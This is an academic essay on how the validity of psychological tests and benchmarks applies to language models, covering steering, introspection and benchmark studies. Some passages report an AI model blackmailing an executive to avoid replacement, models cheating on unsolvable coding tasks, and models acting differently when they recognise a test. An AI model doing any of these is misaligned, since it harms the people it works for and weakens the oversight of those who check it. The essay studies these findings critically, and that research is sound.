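Hsu and colleagues call the steering exploratory and don't claim that the directions mediate the effect of a student's answers on the model's predictions. They showed that adding a direction can change the model's answers, but not that the model used that direction when making the predictions. To test this, someone could give the model a student's answers about loneliness, hold its activation along the loneliness direction at the average value, and see whether its predictions of life satisfaction still followed those answers. Even if the test showed mediation, the result would be about how the model represents the student. The study doesn't show that any of the seven questionnaires measures an attribute of the model.

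### Desperation and calm in Claude

The largest effects of steering on behavior come from work on emotion. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words. For each emotion, they averaged the model's activations over that emotion's stories, subtracted the average over all emotions, and removed the main activation patterns they found in emotionally neutral text.

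There is good evidence that these vectors track the meaning of a situation and not just emotional words. In otherwise identical messages, a user mentioned taking Tylenol and claimed to feel great. The vector for "terrified" was more active in the later layers when the dose was 8,000 milligrams than when it was 1,000.

In one experiment, the model chose between pairs of 64 activities, and the researchers converted its choices into Elo scores, which are used to rank chess players. Being trusted with something important scored 2465, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583. Every pair appeared in both orders, so a preference for the first option couldn't produce the ranking. The researchers then added an emotion vector to the model's activations on the words describing half of the activities. The "blissful" vector raised the scores of those activities by 212 points on average, and the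 "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, if the model had chosen an activity over an unsteered one half the time, it would now choose it about 77% of the time with the "blissful" vector and 15% with the "hostile" vector.

The experiment also examined how scores vary without steering, which most steering studies ignore. Activities that activated the "blissful" vector more strongly tended to have higher scores, and those that activated "hostile" more strongly tended to have lower ones. Across 35 emotions, the strength of this relationship correlated at .85 with the effect of adding the vector. We would expect this if the same representations influenced the model's choices with and without steering.

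But the researchers added the vectors only to the descriptions of the activities. A "hostile" vector on the words "format data into tables" may make the task seem hostile without changing anything like the model's mood. The added vectors were also large, at half the average length of the model's activations. The test of preferences therefore has some validity as a measure of how attractive the model represents an activity as being, but it isn't evidence about how the model feels.

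To test behaviour, Sofroniew and colleagues used much smaller doses and steered throughout the task. In a fictional scenario, an AI system learns that it will be replaced and that the executive in charge is having an affair. An early version of Sonnet 4.5, playing the AI system, blackmailed the executive in 22% of runs.

| Vector | Added | Subtracted |
|---|---|---|
| "Desperate" | 72% | 0% |
| "Calm" | 0% | 66% |

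The steering strength here was 5% of the average length of the activations. The same vectors changed how often the model cheated on programming tasks it could not solve honestly. Cheating rose from about 5% of runs with the "desperate" vector strongly subtracted to about 70% with it strongly added. In one of these runs, the model cheated without any sign of desperation in its text, so a reader looking for emotional language would have missed the change.

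Steering moved scores on two very different tasks in the same direction, so the format of either task is less likely to explain the change. General unpleasantness doesn't fully explain it either, because adding the "sad" vector lowered the rate of blackmail, as did adding "happy". Still, the vectors are not specific to one behavior, since adding "calm" made the model less likely to blackmail and more likely to go along with users' mistaken beliefs.

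Adding a little of the "angry" vector increased blackmail, but adding more reduced it, because the model wrote so angrily that it told the whole company about the affair and had nothing left to threaten with. Strongly subtracting "calm" often had the same result. Someone who looked only at the blackmail rate would have thought the model was behaving better. In Messick's terms, the rate suffers from construct underrepresentation if people interpret it as a measure of harmful conduct in general.

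None of this validates an emotion questionnaire, since the researchers didn't give the model one. They also found no lasting emotional state belonging to the assistant character. The vectors tracked the emotion relevant to the current words, including the user's or a fictional character's. The model may still retrieve the assistant's earlier emotional state when needed, because it can draw on activations from earlier in the conversation. But an item such as "I am often anxious" is meant to measure a stable tendency. For the answer to measure it, a corresponding state in the model would have to vary, and so far nobody has found that state.

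### Reports of injected concepts

A model's report about its present state is easier to check, because researchers can create that state. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic told Claude models that he might inject a "thought" into their activations, and asked whether they detected one and what it was about. The injected "thought" was a vector for a concept such as bread, which he computed by taking the model's activations when a user asked about bread and subtracting the average for other words.

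Claude Opus 4.1, the most recent model in the study, detected and named the injected concept in about 20% of trials at the best layer and injection strength. In 100 trials without an injection, neither it nor any other publicly released Claude model claimed to notice one. Lindsey required the model to say it had noticed something before naming the concept, so it could not have worked out the answer by reading its own words.

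Lindsey calls a self-description grounded if it causally depends on the state it describes and would change if that state changed. This is very close to Borsboom's condition for a valid test. The experiment also avoids the usual problem of naming a direction, since the question is whether the activations contain something unusual, and the researcher knows they do because he added it.

A bread vector could make the model say "bread" without any awareness of its own state, but that doesn't easily explain why the model would first say it had detected something. When Lindsey added the vectors during unrelated questions to which the correct answer was no, the model didn't say yes more often, which suggests that the vectors don't simply make "yes" more likely. The model also didn't seem to claim a detection just so it could mention bread, since it still detected the injection 18% of the time when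 the prompt let it talk about any concept it liked if it had noticed nothing.

A positive report is much more informative than a negative one. Suppose half of all trials contain an injection, and the model correctly reports 20% of these and never reports an injection that isn't there. The absence of a report then lowers the probability of an injection only from 50% to 0.4/0.9, or about 44%.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* repeated the experiment with open models, mainly Google's Gemma 3 27B, and gives a better argument against a simple push towards "yes". Suppose the model says yes only when the injected vector v has a large enough component along some direction w, so that w·v > c for some positive c. Then −v can't also produce a yes, because w·(−v) would be negative. The researchers took pairs of concepts that the model detected well and injected both the difference between them,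 v, and its opposite, −v. The model detected both in 23% of pairs, which a single direction can't explain.

They also found that detecting an injection and naming it rely on largely different mechanisms in different layers. A scale that added the two kinds of success into one "introspection" score would therefore combine two attributes. Lindsey's results fit this, because strong enough random vectors, which stand for no known concept, also led to detection in 9 of 100 trials. The yes-or-no question seems to measure whether something is disturbing the activations, while the follow-up question measures which concept they contain.

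Nobody injects vectors into a chatbot in ordinary use, so these experiments don't show what explains ordinary self-reports. Lindsey tested something closer to an ordinary self-report. He put an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's reply and then asked whether the model had meant to say it, without mentioning injections. The model usually answered that the word was an accident. When he added the bread vector to the activations from before the reply, the model tended to answer that the word was intended. Its answer therefore depended partly on its earlier activations, not just the text.

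Training can also keep a model from reporting a state it could otherwise report. When *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* removed the direction that makes Gemma refuse requests, the model detected 64% of injections instead of 11%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7%. The paper suggests that training had taught the model to deny having thoughts or internal states. Such a habit would lower its score on an anxiety questionnaire, whatever its activations contained.

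## Should the consequences of testing a language model count towards validity?

Suppose a model scores low on an anxiety questionnaire because it learned in training to deny having internal states, and its developer, reassured by the score, stops looking for signs of distress. By Messick's rule, any resulting harm counts against interpreting the score as a measure of anxiety, because the harm comes from a habit of denial that is irrelevant to anxiety. A causal realist would reply that the habit had distorted the score before anyone acted on it, so the harm adds nothing to the case against the questionnaire.

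### Who bears the consequences

The consequences of testing a language model fall mostly on people rather than on the model, which has no career to lose. In a school exam, the pupil who fails is usually the one who loses a place or a diploma.

Some of these people are users. A lonely man might choose a chatbot because its maker reports that it is warm and emotionally stable, and then confide in a system that only flatters him. Sühr and colleagues worry that news of chatbots passing the bar exam encourages misplaced trust. They mention three lawyers whom a judge in Wyoming sanctioned for citing cases that an AI system invented. But they don't show that the lawyers relied on an exam score, so the case is weak evidence of harm from testing.

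Developers and regulators also act on scores. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) points out that Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act refers to benchmarks as indicators of whether a model poses systemic risk. A developer whose model is classified as posing systemic risk has many more obligations. Scores also affect rival developers. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) argues that high scores bring prestige, citations and trust, and that these rewards increasingly go to well-funded laboratories because competitive models are expensive to build.

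Social groups may suffer if researchers report stereotypes as a model's traits. In one of Lin's examples, a model rates people from some groups as less competent, and researchers interpret this as the model's own attitude although it comes from the training text. In another, someone uses a chatbot's personality scores to describe the groups it was simulating. The second mistake is worse because it presents a stereotype as a finding about people. The first may not be a mistake, since people also pick up prejudices from what they read and hear, and a model that consistently rates some groups lower has a real tendency to do so, wherever it came from.

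Testing may also have consequences for the model itself. Anthropic included a long welfare assessment in its system card (a developer's published report on a model) for Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model. According to *Section 5*, an online summary of the assessment, the company considers it increasingly likely that such models have experiences or welfare that matter, and thinks that distress could also make them misbehave. If a welfare test is invalid, people could overlook real suffering or make sacrifices for a system that feels nothing.

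### How testing changes the models

Once a test is on the internet, its questions can end up in the training text of later models. This has likely happened to GSM8K, a popular benchmark of grade-school maths problems. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, note that scores drop significantly on new questions of the same kind. If a model solves 90% of the published problems and 80% of equally difficult new ones, the ten-point gap is a rough estimate of how much exposure to the published problems raised its score.

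Exposure to a personality questionnaire may make a model's answers more coherent without necessarily raising its score, because the questions have no right answers. Lin notes that items from the Big Five Inventory appear word for word in text collected from the web. A model that has learned which items belong together can answer them consistently, so a high alpha may partly reflect how well known the questionnaire is. Lin reports that this coherence can disappear when the wording is less familiar.

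Rewording a test's items is a useful way to check whether a model's answers depend on the exact wording. In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung and colleagues used GPT-5 to help rephrase tests of sexism, racism and morality, then gave both versions to 17 models and 150 Americans. Most of the models were about as consistent across the two versions as the people were, so their answers didn't depend much on the exact wording. The answers may still have depended on familiar ideas about how one should respond to such questions.

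Testing also changes models when developers train towards the score, which they can do without showing the model any test questions. Suppose a developer tries twenty equally good training recipes, and the chance variation in each benchmark result has a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The best of the twenty results will be about 2.8 points too high on average. If the developer keeps that recipe and repeats the process for the next model, the methods gradually come to suit the benchmark. Bean and colleagues think this can happen even when everyone acts in good faith.

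Branford and Kraft describe suspicions that developers choose training examples to resemble SWE-Bench, a test of programming. They also quote Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, who said that the 2025 results for Meta's Llama 4 models "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. Scores collected from different models don't show how well any one model performs across the benchmarks.

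A developer who trains a model to the test changes every copy of it, whereas a teacher who teaches to the test affects only their own classes. Anthropic's training of Claude on dilemmas close to its own blackmail test lowered the score on that test without improving behaviour on wider audits. Developers have probably done less of this training for personality tests than for programming tests, because personality scores matter less to sales. That could change if companies start to advertise their models' psychological health.

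### What AI researchers have taken from Messick

*Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (2023) presents a framework, explicitly based on Messick's theory, for judging the metrics used to score computer-written text. It focuses on the inferences people draw from a score and divides validity into two types, concurrent and construct. Later work has also borrowed selectively from Messick.

Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. They define construct validity much as Messick does, as the degree to which a score provides evidence for claims about the phenomenon of interest. Of the papers, 78.2% defined what they were measuring, but the reviewers considered 47.8% of those definitions contested, with "harmlessness" a typical example. Only about 41% of the benchmarks therefore had a widely accepted definition (0.782 × 0.522). Only 53.4% of the papers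 offered any evidence that the benchmark was valid, and 16.0% used statistical tests or uncertainty estimates to compare results.

These figures are approximate. When two reviewers read the same paper, their agreement averaged .52 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. The review also left out benchmarks that companies released outside conferences, and those may be better or worse. But nearly half the papers gave no reason to believe that their benchmark measured what they said it did, and this main weakness is too large for disagreement between reviewers to explain.

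The review covers most of the kinds of evidence Messick described but barely covers consequences. The reviewers looked for signs of several traditional kinds of validity, including content, predictive and discriminant validity. They make eight recommendations, but none is for benchmark makers to find out what happened when people used the scores. Makers of educational tests have mostly neglected the same question, even though their professional standards call for such evidence.

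Salaudeen and colleagues include consequences but reject a single, unified validity. They distinguish content, criterion, construct, external and consequential validity, and judge each one for a particular claim. They keep the types separate mainly because, in practice, some claims need less evidence than others. If scores on olympiad mathematics reliably predict scores on textbook linear algebra problems, people can use them for that prediction without knowing which ability they measure. The claim that a model reasons like a human expert would need much more evidence. Salaudeen and colleagues follow Lissitz and Samuelsen in separating the types, who objected to Messick placing everything under construct validity.

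Salaudeen and colleagues illustrate consequential validity with GPQA, a set of very difficult multiple-choice science questions. A company might take a high score as evidence of general reasoning ability and replace its staff with a system that is good only at structured questions. This would be a bad outcome, but it does not require a separate kind of validity. The questions leave out most of what general reasoning involves. This problem is called construct underrepresentation, and they already cover it under content and construct validity.

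Their advice about decisions is more useful. They want stronger evidence when a mistake would do more harm, so a claim about reasoning needs more support if a hospital will use it to prioritise patients than if someone will use it to design a puzzle game. Here the consequences determine how much evidence is enough, but they don't affect how likely it is that the score measures reasoning.

### A low score for sexism

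Jung and colleagues compared language models' questionnaire scores with their behaviour in ordinary tasks. The sexism questionnaire contained statements such as "Women seek to gain power by getting control over men." In the matching task, the models wrote reference letters for 24 women and 24 men with the same ages and occupations. In the racism task, white and Black users asked which neighbourhoods to move to in ten American cities, and the researchers compared the prosperity of the areas the models recommended.

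The questionnaire scores seemed reasonable when compared with one another. Models with higher sexism scores tended to have higher racism scores, as people do, though the correlation of .47 is only suggestive because with 17 models it would have to reach about .49 to pass the usual two-sided significance test. But for both sexism and racism, models with lower questionnaire scores tended to behave *worse* in the tasks. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a low sexism score, yet its letters for women contained many words about warmth and kindness, which can count against a candidate for a demanding job.

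Jung and colleagues warn that a company could deploy a biased model because of its low score. They don't report a case of this, but Messick's rule can still be applied to the harm they describe. One explanation they give for the score is that blunt questions about women trigger guardrails, which are trained restrictions on what a model will say, while a request for a reference letter does not. If so, the low score comes from construct-irrelevant variance. The questionnaire also asks only for opinions, so if the company interprets the score as a measure of sexism in general, there is construct underrepresentation too. Less provocative questions might avoid the guardrails, but only a test that includes tasks such as writing letters would cover the missing behaviour.

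The test of behaviour has a fault of its own. To measure stereotyping, the researchers counted words from published lists, and the list of stereotypically female words includes "her" and "him" but not "his". Imagine two letters of 300 words that are identical except for the candidate's sex. Each has eight possessive pronouns, four object pronouns and six other words from the list, so the woman's letter contains 18 listed words and the man's contains 10. The measure of stereotyping for this list is

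(18/282) / (10/290) ≈ 1.85

where 1 would mean no difference. The final score averages this with four other lists, which reduces the error but doesn't remove it. Models that use more pronouns could therefore seem more sexist than models that repeat the candidate's name.

The housing task does not have this problem, so the result for racism is more convincing. Within a model family, larger models often had lower racism scores but made more biased recommendations. This may be only because they know more about which neighbourhoods have many Black residents. That explanation would matter to someone trying to measure prejudice, but it would not reduce the harm to a Black user who moved to a poorer area because of the advice.

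### A limit on dishonesty

xAI (2025), the company behind the chatbot Grok, made a benchmark score a condition of release. Its risk framework required a model to be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test that compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure to lie. The company adopted this limit as part of its plan for avoiding a loss of control over AI. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that MASK has "almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment risk".

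If xAI interprets the score as a measure of that risk, the objection describes construct underrepresentation, because a model might tell the truth under pressure and still resist being shut down or copy itself to other computers. But if the score is only supposed to show how often a model lies under pressure, it may be sound. The problem would then be the decision to accept any rate below one half. A model that lied in 49 cases out of 100 would pass, even if the test measured honesty more accurately.

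The score could also be wrong as a measure of honesty. xAI admits that a model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. Suppose a model lies 40% of the time in tests it recognises and 60% of the time elsewhere. It would pass because it recognised the test, which is a source of construct-irrelevant variance. xAI's standing instructions tell the model not to deceive users, which could also distort the score. A commenter on the LessWrong post points out that business customers can write their own instructions. If xAI ran MASK with its usual instructions, the result may not apply to those customers' chatbots.

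Under xAI's framework of June 2026, the final decision to release a model depends on an overall judgment of the evidence, including how reliable the evaluations were (xAI, 2026). The section on loss of control names no benchmark and sets no numerical limit. Relying on overall judgment is closer to what Messick recommended, but it gives outsiders less to check than a published number did.

### A psychiatrist's assessment of Claude

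For the Claude Mythos Preview system card, a clinical psychiatrist held about 20 hours of psychodynamic sessions with the model, which are conversations meant to bring out underlying conflicts and ways of coping with them. According to *Overview*, another online summary of the card, the psychiatrist found that the model had a relatively healthy personality organisation, with some concerns about being alone and about the continuity of its identity. Only 2% of its responses used psychological defences (ways of keeping painful thoughts at a distance), compared with 15% for Claude Opus 4.

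The fall from 15% to 2% could mean that the newer model has fewer conflicts to defend against, or that training gave it a calmer way of talking about itself. If training did change how it talks, and Anthropic ignored real distress because of the result, the harm would come from construct-irrelevant variance. If the result is accurate but Anthropic uses it to justify giving the model more unpleasant work, the assessment is sound and the decision is bad.

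In addition to conversations with the model, the card reports Anthropic's results from emotion probes, which estimate from a model's activations which emotions it is representing. During training, the model sometimes intended one word, produced another and got stuck trying to correct itself. When this happened, the probes showed a pattern consistent with distress. This evidence depends less than conversation does on how the model has learned to describe itself, but it still needs validation, because a model can represent distress without being distressed.

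A phrase like "relatively healthy personality" could also mislead readers of the card. A user might take it as a reason to trust Claude with a personal crisis, although sessions about Claude's own conflicts don't test how well it helps other people. If Anthropic never suggested this use, Messick would call it misuse and not count it against the assessment.

### The causal realist's reply

Because Borsboom separates validity from the ethics of testing, he would say that the sexism questionnaire is valid or invalid before anyone uses its scores. The first case supports him. Jung and colleagues found their evidence by comparing scores with behaviour, and nobody had to be harmed first. If women had lost jobs because of a biased chatbot, researchers might have discovered the problem that way, but the evidence about the questionnaire would still have been the mismatch between scores and letters.

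His separation also works well for MASK. It keeps the question of whether pressure to lie reveals a model's dishonesty, which is about the test, apart from the question of how much risk xAI should accept in setting its limit of one half. Calling both questions "validity" could hide the second, because a company might answer criticism of its limit with evidence that the benchmark is accurate. Messick's rule usually leads to the same separation, but only after someone has said what the score is supposed to show. Bean and colleagues' figures suggest that benchmark makers often don't say this.

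Assessments of Claude's welfare give the causal realist a stronger argument. An incorrect assessment can harm Claude only if Claude has welfare, and the assessment is partly meant to help establish whether it does. So nobody can use harm to Claude as evidence about the assessment without first answering that question another way. This difficulty hardly arises in human testing, because everyone already agrees that a wrong score can harm a pupil.

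Secrecy around a test is a less obvious case. Branford and Kraft report that OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, and that its maker, Epoch AI, agreed to keep the funding secret until OpenAI had announced its o3 model. OpenAI's promise not to train on the problems was only verbal. If OpenAI kept that promise, the scores could be as accurate as they would have been under a public contract, so Branford and Kraft go too far when they conclude that such behaviour "invalidates the very idea of AI evaluation". But outsiders lost a good reason to believe the scores, which Borsboom would describe as a problem of validation.

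His reply is less complete when testing changes the models. He can accept that a benchmark stops measuring mathematical skill once models have memorised the answers, since the causes of the scores have changed. But a researcher who checked those causes only before publishing the benchmark would not know about the change. To detect it, someone has to keep part of the test secret, as Bean and colleagues recommend, and test each new generation of models on both parts to see whether scores have risen faster on the published one.

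## Which conception of validity does the psychology of language models need?

A causal realist and a follower of Messick would both advise benchmark makers to keep some questions secret, but they disagree about what such precautions have to establish. Researchers who study language models disagree about this too.

Sühr and colleagues adopt Borsboom's definition, while admitting that no universal checklist shows whether a test meets it. They recommend gathering evidence through nomological networks, as Cronbach and Meehl did. Freiesleben would use these networks without adopting Borsboom's definition. Lin combines Messick's tradition with standards for drawing conclusions from experiments, and asks for more evidence as claims become more ambitious.

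### Freiesleben's argument

Freiesleben writes about capabilities such as reasoning, but his argument applies equally to traits such as extraversion. It has five steps:

1. On the causal view, a benchmark measures reasoning only if reasoning exists in the model and causes the scores.
2. Nobody has shown that models possess reasoning as an internal attribute, rather than just behaving in ways that resemble human reasoning.
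3. People who hold the causal view have the burden of showing it.
4. The unified view avoids this burden, but says too little about what "reasoning" means.
5. A nomological network gives the word a meaning without assuming that reasoning exists in the model.

He concludes that networks are the best foundation for current research on what language models can do.

Nobody has shown this, but only someone who claims that a particular benchmark is valid has to show it. Borsboom requires only that the causal relation exist, whereas Freiesleben writes as if the causal view required researchers to demonstrate a mechanism. Doctors can agree on what would count as a cure for a disease before anyone has found one, and the lack of a cure is no reason to loosen the definition. A causal realist can likewise say that we don't yet know whether any benchmark measures reasoning.

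One of three replies Freiesleben considers to his argument is that of a causal realist, who might say that if reasoning doesn't exist in models, researchers should stop talking as if they could measure it. He finds this too restrictive, because words like "reasoning" help people describe and predict what models do. But the realist can keep these words, since an average over reasoning benchmarks, like socioeconomic status, could be a useful index without being a cause. The realist would only have to stop saying that a model solved a problem *because* it reasons well.

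The realist might instead identify a capability with the behaviour itself. Freiesleben answers that success on one kind of task doesn't cause success on another, so the arrows in a causal diagram would represent only statistical dependence, and the diagram would just be a nomological network. He is right if a capability is nothing but behaviour. But it might be a disposition with some basis in the weights, as the fragility of a glass has a basis in its molecular structure. A glassmaker can temper a glass and see that it breaks less easily without knowing what happened to the molecules. Similarly, researchers can change a disposition by fine-tuning without knowing where in the weights it is, as Plunkett's team did when they trained random preferences into GPT-4o. Freiesleben does not consider this kind of evidence.

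The last reply appeals to interpretability, the study of what happens inside models. Freiesleben thinks this research has mostly identified mechanisms for narrow things, such as addition, the Golden Gate Bridge or facts about Paris. Only robust links between internal structures and complex capabilities would convince him.

### What steering adds

Some recent experiments steer models with much broader concepts than a bridge. Steering with Anthropic's vector for "desperate" changed how often Claude blackmailed an executive and cheated on programming tasks. In *Don't Ask* (2026), researchers steered models along directions for concepts such as wellbeing throughout 40 conversations on everyday topics, and had the models rate themselves numerically on each concept. The rating moved significantly in the expected direction in 25 of 32 combinations of model and concept. The steering also applied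 to the model's own answers, so a rating could have depended on a state already present when the question was asked or on one that arose while the model answered.

However, directions for broad concepts are often unspecific. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) describes an attempt to steer two small open models with a direction for consciousness, built from answers that claim or deny it. Steering shifted ratings of mental attributes, such as having feelings, and of plainly false attributes, such as holding a passport, by almost the same amount. The direction seems to represent a general tendency to say yes to questions about oneself, and the researchers decided not to use the results as evidence about consciousness.

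Freiesleben's complaint about narrow concepts is therefore out of date, at least for emotions. His demand for robust links still applies, because Frising and Balcells's extraversion direction had no effect once the prompt described a character. None of these experiments were about reasoning, which is his main example.

Results in which a model's self-description and its behaviour diverge seem to support him further. Banayeeanzade and colleagues found that personality training changed questionnaire answers more than writing style. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, some steering directions changed what models said about risk and others changed what they did. Combining one direction of each kind with opposite signs moved reported and actual risk-taking in opposite directions in 69% to 89% of combinations, depending on the model. This makes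 it hard to argue that a single willingness to take risks produces both.

But a nomological network for risk-taking would also include the claim that models which describe themselves as daring take more risks. If they don't, either the network or one of the measures is wrong. The results therefore support Freiesleben's doubts about what exists in models, but give no reason to prefer his alternative. The steering experiment moved the two outputs in opposite directions, which shows that they have at least partly separate causes. A weak correlation could not have shown this, because it might have come from noisy measurement. People's risk-taking also varies a great deal between areas such as money and sport, so "willingness to take risks" may cover several attributes.

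### Is the unified view too thin?

Freiesleben, like Borsboom, thinks Messick and Kane mix measurement with the ethics of using tests. He also thinks they focus so much on what people infer from scores that they neglect what the scores measure.

An article he wrote with a colleague is kinder to Kane. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, summarise Kane's approach as

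M(F) ∧ A → I

where M(F) is the measured performance of a set of models F, A is a list of assumptions, and I is the conclusion that someone wants to draw. Researchers check the assumptions, as Kane did for the placement test, and narrow the conclusion if the evidence is weak.

One of Freiesleben and Zezulka's cases is the Fragile Families Challenge, a competition to predict how young people's lives would turn out. All the entries predicted badly, which led some researchers to wonder whether lives are inherently unpredictable. To conclude that they are, we would have to assume that more data or better questions wouldn't have helped. Freiesleben and Zezulka find too little support for this assumption, and conclude only that predictions from the data normally available will probably be poor.

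A conclusion about reasoning would need a theory of what reasoning is and how it relates to other capabilities, which could be a nomological network. Kane accepted that conclusions about theoretical constructs usually need such a theory, so a follower of Kane who left "reasoning" undefined would not have done what his approach requires. Neither Kane's approach nor Cronbach and Meehl's supplies the theory, though Cronbach and Meehl's describes the form it should take.

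### How networks do in practice

Freiesleben wants researchers to draw the network before they write tests. He suggests starting from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human abilities, which has narrow tasks at the bottom, broad abilities such as reasoning above them, and a general factor at the top. The researcher might predict that reasoning scores will rise with working memory and be unrelated to emotional intelligence. She then builds a benchmark for each task, tests many models, and compares the correlations with her predictions.

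Borsboom doubted that networks in psychology could ever be detailed enough to single out one attribute. Freiesleben replies that researchers can easily give the same language model dozens of tests, which is hard to do with people. Two studies from 2026 show the results of testing language models this way.

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 17 of capabilities and 39 of safety. They grouped the benchmarks by the concept each was meant to measure and left out eight that barely separated the models or depended too much on answer formatting. They then checked whether the rest ranked the models in the same order.

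Benchmarks of the same capability mostly agreed with each other, but benchmarks of bias, of refusing harmful requests, and of detecting unsafe content often did not, and some correlations were near zero or negative.

Desai and colleagues found that reasoning benchmarks agreed with knowledge benchmarks about as well as benchmarks of the same kind agreed with each other. They also predicted the models' answers to single questions, using either one ability for a pair of benchmarks or a separate ability for each. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, using separate abilities improved the predictions by 0.016 for two reasoning benchmarks and by 0.011 for one reasoning and one knowledge benchmark. Neither result showed any sign that reasoning and knowledge were different abilities.

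A shared scoring format predicted agreement between two benchmarks more strongly than a shared concept did. In a regression, the coefficients were .28 for format and .14 for concept. When formats were distinguished only by whether another language model had judged the answers, the coefficient for format rose to .53 and the coefficient for concept fell to −.06.

The study also covers BBQ, often the only bias benchmark that companies report for new models. In one of its questions, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to say who is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model might answer "John" because of a stereotype or because it reasons badly. The models' accuracy on BBQ agreed more closely with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by .15 on average.

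Some of the expected relations appeared. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. Other researchers had written separate benchmarks for excessive refusal because of this tendency.

The network approach is therefore good for detecting that something is wrong, but much worse for identifying what. Bias benchmarks may disagree because some are bad or because bias is several different things, and Desai and colleagues explicitly decline to treat the weak correlations as evidence of poor construction. Freiesleben recognises this difficulty, which philosophers call the Duhem–Quine problem: when a prediction fails, logic alone doesn't determine whether the theory or the measurement is at fault. He would usually suspect the benchmark first, because benchmark design is still immature.

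Intervening on a model could sometimes be better than relying on a presumption. For example, someone could fine-tune a copy of a model on logic puzzles that never mention people. If the copy became more accurate on BBQ, but the reference letters it writes for women and men still differed as much as before, that would be good evidence that the accuracy score depends on reasoning.

### When two tests of validity disagree

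Even clear correlations need interpreting. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) asked whether benchmarks that imitate paid professional work measure anything beyond general ability. The main analysis used the scores of 96 model configurations (models at particular effort settings) on twelve benchmarks, four of them economic.

In a structural test, the economic benchmarks did not form a factor of their own. When Zhu extracted three factors, one accounted for 74.5% of the shared variation. The second dimension was weaker than it would have been in random data.

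A predictive test hid one benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven, using either their plain average or the three factors. For economic benchmarks, the factors reduced the typical error from 0.474 to 0.433 standard deviations. In squared error, the improvement is

0.474² − 0.433² ≈ 0.037

with a 95% interval of 0.019 to 0.055. On this test, one general score misses something.

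The two results conflict less than they seem to. The three factors improved predictions of the eight non-economic benchmarks slightly more, by 0.048 on average, so the gain is not evidence of a specifically economic ability. Zhu also kept the other three economic benchmarks as predictors when hiding one. The advantage reversed with prediction methods based on decision trees, although these fitted the data worse. The predictive test suggests that the twelve benchmarks have more than one dimension, but not that professional work is one of them. Zhu sensibly advises anyone who makes a validity claim to state which test it passed, because a company could otherwise report only the favourable one.

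Release date also accounted for about half of the variation in scores on the main factor. This makes it harder to interpret any network of benchmarks. Sühr and colleagues imagine a new test called IntelliBench. As evidence that it measures intelligence, its makers point out that models that do well on older intelligence benchmarks also do well on it. If the older benchmarks instead measure the amount of computing used in training, the agreement shows only that IntelliBench measures it too.

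Freiesleben's answer to Borsboom therefore depends on what the extra benchmarks add. Every pair of Zhu's twelve benchmarks correlated positively, with an average correlation of .79. If these correlations arise mostly because newer models are better at everything, a thirteenth benchmark that correlated just as strongly with the others would hardly help to distinguish reasoning from knowledge. A prediction that two abilities are unrelated would also tend to fail, whatever the abilities were.

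Personality networks have a similar problem. *Beyond Persona Prompting* points out that a model may treat all desirable traits alike and give the simulated people who have them better outcomes of every kind. This halo would produce many of the correlations that psychologists expect, even if the model had learned nothing about individual traits. The paper's solution is to predict each outcome from all five Big Five traits at once. That helps, but a halo can still leave traces. Suppose that, after reversing neuroticism, all five traits correlate at .5 with each other and with the outcome. Each trait then gets a weight of

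0.5 / (1 + 4 × 0.5) ≈ 0.17

Small positive weights for every trait are therefore what a halo effect would produce. The evidence would be more convincing if conscientiousness predicted school grades and agreeableness did not.

Freiesleben concedes to Borsboom that correlations do not prove causation, but he thinks they are at least necessary for it, since any real causal structure should produce systematic correlations. However, one cause can cancel out the correlation that another would produce. Suppose developers train a model to describe itself as cautious whenever they notice that it gambles a lot. Willingness to take risks might then raise self-reported risk within every model and still be unrelated to it across models. There may also be no correlation if the models hardly differ in the attribute. A failed prediction is therefore a good reason to examine a test more closely, but it doesn't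 prove the test invalid.

### Lin's scale of claims

Lin starts from the claim a researcher wants to make. The review combines two traditions, and its causal part is not the same as Borsboom's causal view. One tradition asks what a score means. The other comes from research on experimental design, and asks whether a manipulation really produced an effect and whether the effect extends to other settings. Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, specifies the evidence for four uses of a model:

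- A research tool, such as a model that sorts diary entries by mood, needs to be accurate and, if researchers use it repeatedly, consistent.
- An evaluation target is a model whose own patterns researchers describe, for example as resembling anxiety. This needs evidence about the content, reliability and structure of the test, how the model produces its answers, relations to other measures, and consequences.
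- A human simulator must also reproduce the answers of a particular population.
- A cognitive model is one that researchers use to explain how human minds work. This needs interventions inside the model as well, such as disabling the part that supposedly produces the behaviour.

The scale discourages researchers from making large claims from small checks. For example, GPT-4 correctly answered 97.5% of one set of questions about false beliefs, but 0% when an object was *on* a box instead of *in* it. The first score would have been acceptable evidence that the model could answer questions worded that way, but not that it understood beliefs.

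Lin's scale has no place for claims that explain a language model's behaviour without describing a human mind, such as the claim that a state of desperation makes Claude more likely to blackmail someone. A researcher who makes this claim needs an intervention as much as any cognitive scientist does, yet Lin requires such evidence only of cognitive models and marks it as not applicable to evaluation targets. This is hard to reconcile with Lin's own review, which uses Borsboom's two conditions to explain why good statistics don't show what a score refers to. The scale would be better if it required interventions whenever a researcher says that an attribute explains what a model does.

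### Three claims about one score

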